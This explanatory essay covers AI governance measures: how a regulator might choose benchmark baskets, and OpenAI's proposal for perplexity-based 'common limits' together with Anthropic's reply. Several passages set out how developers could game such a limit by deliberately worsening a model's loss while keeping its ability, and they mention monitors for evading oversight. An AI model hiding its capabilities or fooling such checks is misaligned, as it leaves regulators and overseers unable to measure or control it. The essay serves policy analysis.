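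Inspect Evals is the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-to-run benchmarks for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework. Hobbhahn and colleagues link to versions in this collection for five of their six benchmarks, and to OpenAI's own code for the sixth, MLE-bench. They suggest that a regulator could provide its official versions in Inspect, and that the question-and-answer tests would need little adaptation. This would save work and reduce differences between harnesses. It would also give whoever decides what enters the collection some influence over European law, because a regulator short of time will prefer a test that already runs.

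### Safeguards that leave room for judgement

An authority can keep its discretion over which benchmarks to use and still commit to a choice early. Before a review period begins, it could write down the basket of benchmarks, their weights and its reasons for choosing them, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. Providers wouldn't know which tests to game. When the period ended, the authority would release the document, and anyone could check that it hadn't chosen the basket after seeing the results. This works only if the authority runs the tests, because providers can't test themselves on a secret basket.

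Another option is to publish the results under alternative baskets. The four benchmarks in the JRC example can form 11 baskets of two or more. With plain averages, Qwen scores higher than GPT-4o in all seven baskets that include MATH-level-5 and lower in the four that don't. A table of these results would show that Qwen's legal status depends on one test, and the authority would have to defend its choice of that test. If a model were above the threshold in all 11 baskets, lobbying over which one to use would be largely pointless.

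The authority would also need to keep the list of alternatives fixed. Otherwise, it could add ones that supported its decision until they outnumbered the rest.

Conflict disclosures should cover funding, authorship and early access to questions, and the FrontierMath case shows why they have to come before people rely on the scores. But readers can do little with a disclosure except trust the result less. A stronger rule would let experts explain a benchmark they had built or been paid for, but not vote on it.

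Fixed removal dates address the opposite problem, where a benchmark stays because nobody wants to argue about dropping it. The authority could, for example, remove each benchmark after two years unless there is a fresh case for keeping it. But providers would also know the dates. If Alibaba knew that MATH-level-5 would leave the basket in January, it could delay releasing a model like Qwen until February. Running the old and new baskets side by side for six months, and applying the duties to any model above the line on either, would remove most of that incentive.

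### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing in public about a measure that would have larger consequences than the JRC formula. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity depends on how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining produces the base model, which learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In later training, largely reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, working code and other successes. Perplexity measures only the base model.

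Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

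N is the number of tokens, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better, and they always rank models in the same order.

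OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

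*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, a model at 0.70 would follow one at 0.80 in about eight months. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

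Some research supports the idea that loss tracks ability. Du (2024) reports that models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on various tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data, and that some abilities appeared only once loss fell below a certain level. However, the models in that study shared a text collection, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and architecture, while models from competing companies share none of these.

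A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two tokens. The first gives the right token a 60% probability every time, so it gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right token 99% nine times and 40% once. It gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10 because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy.

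### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

First, loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

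| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders can't check an internal index, but OpenAI's chart supports the same point without it. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Loss has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it may describe progress better in 2026 than in earlier years.

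Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), says he thinks a company could evade a limit this way at almost no cost, for example by adjusting how it trains.

The third is that developers who can't improve pretraining will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but it doesn't show that such a limit would increase the overall risk, since weaker base models might also gain less from reinforcement learning.

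Kaplan would also track a capability score taken after all training (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already announced a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Kaplan links the measures to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training an internal model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

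Pachocki's and Kaplan's positions are closer than headlines about a rejected speed limit suggest. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start, and 凤凰网 describes Kaplan's measures as additions to loss, though Faisal describes them as a replacement for a single cap on loss. But a capability index again requires someone to choose benchmarks. If companies agreed to stop at a score of 180, for example, each would have a reason to argue for tests on which its own models do badly.

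### How easily perplexity can move

A shared limit on pre-training perplexity would reward a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the model assigns zero probability to tokens containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite on any test text that includes one.

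A milder version of the trick would be enough. Suppose a model gave one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, when it could have given 50%. Its loss would rise by 0.13, which would cancel about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An auditor who looked at the individual probabilities would notice. But Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, so they want auditors to read the training algorithms and data and to give suspicious models extra training that might bring out hidden ability. It may sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or to train models to predict several tokens at once.

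Comparing loss per token across models with different tokenizers is unfair even when everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. The following invented example uses two models that predict the same 1,000 characters equally well.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
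| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total loss for the text | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly replied that this adjustment was easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet. The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

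Outside commentators mostly favoured publishing the data but were divided on the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many possible limits. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thought it a much better guide than computing power alone, because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan's reply supports this by reporting that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

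Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be good but prefer other ways of slowing development. Besides gaming, their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that doing this deliberately would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game.

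Pachocki's essay doesn't specify who would judge compliance with the limit, and Larsen and colleagues support the limit only if a reasonable third party does. So even if the limit is a precise number, someone has to use discretion to decide which text to use, which adjustments are fair, and when a strange result is cheating.

### Perplexity against the five criteria

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their criteria for a basket of benchmarks that identifies advanced models, but the criteria can also be used to check a measure for limiting those models. When that measure is perplexity, the result depends on whether one judges the method in general or the particular test that OpenAI ran.

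| Criterion | Perplexity as a method | OpenAI's test on its own code |
|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | Met | Not met |
| Generality | Partly met | Partly met, with narrower evidence |
| No saturation | Met so far, though the one-point rule can't apply | Met for recent base models |
| Public availability | Possible with a shared text | Not met |
| Cost | Met | Met |

AI researchers have long used loss to track training, so the method is widely accepted. But a benchmark also needs fixed tasks, and only OpenAI has reported results on this sample of code. The JRC treats use in comparisons between leading models as a sign of acceptance, but that sign is missing here because companies rarely publish their losses.

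Generality is the hardest criterion to judge. Predicting varied text well takes many kinds of knowledge, and Du's results link loss to performance on several tasks. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, and perplexity on a sample of one company's code is weak evidence of ability in medicine or Hindi. A selector could still admit perplexity under the second half of the criterion, because it adds information about pretraining that the rest of the basket lacks.

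The saturation rule requires a known best possible score. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible when a programmer could have picked any of several names for a variable. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero, but nobody knows its value. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself lists this unknown floor as a weakness. The scores still clearly separate new base models. They can't separate GPT-4o, o1 and o3 because the differences between those models arose after pretraining, not because the models have reached the floor.

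OpenAI's private code fails the availability test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. Publishing it, however, would give a provider under a limit a reason to train its model to predict the text badly. The usual concern, that providers will memorise a published text, doesn't apply here, because memorising it would lower the model's loss and bring it closer to the limit. Keeping the text hidden would prevent deliberate bad prediction, but the authority would then need special access to each base model's probabilities.

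Measuring perplexity easily meets the cost criterion because the model only has to read. At Claude Fable 5's list price, a million-token text would cost about $10, a hundredth of the JRC limit. That price doesn't include checking for sabotage. Reading a company's training code and data, then retraining a suspect model, would take one person far more than three days.
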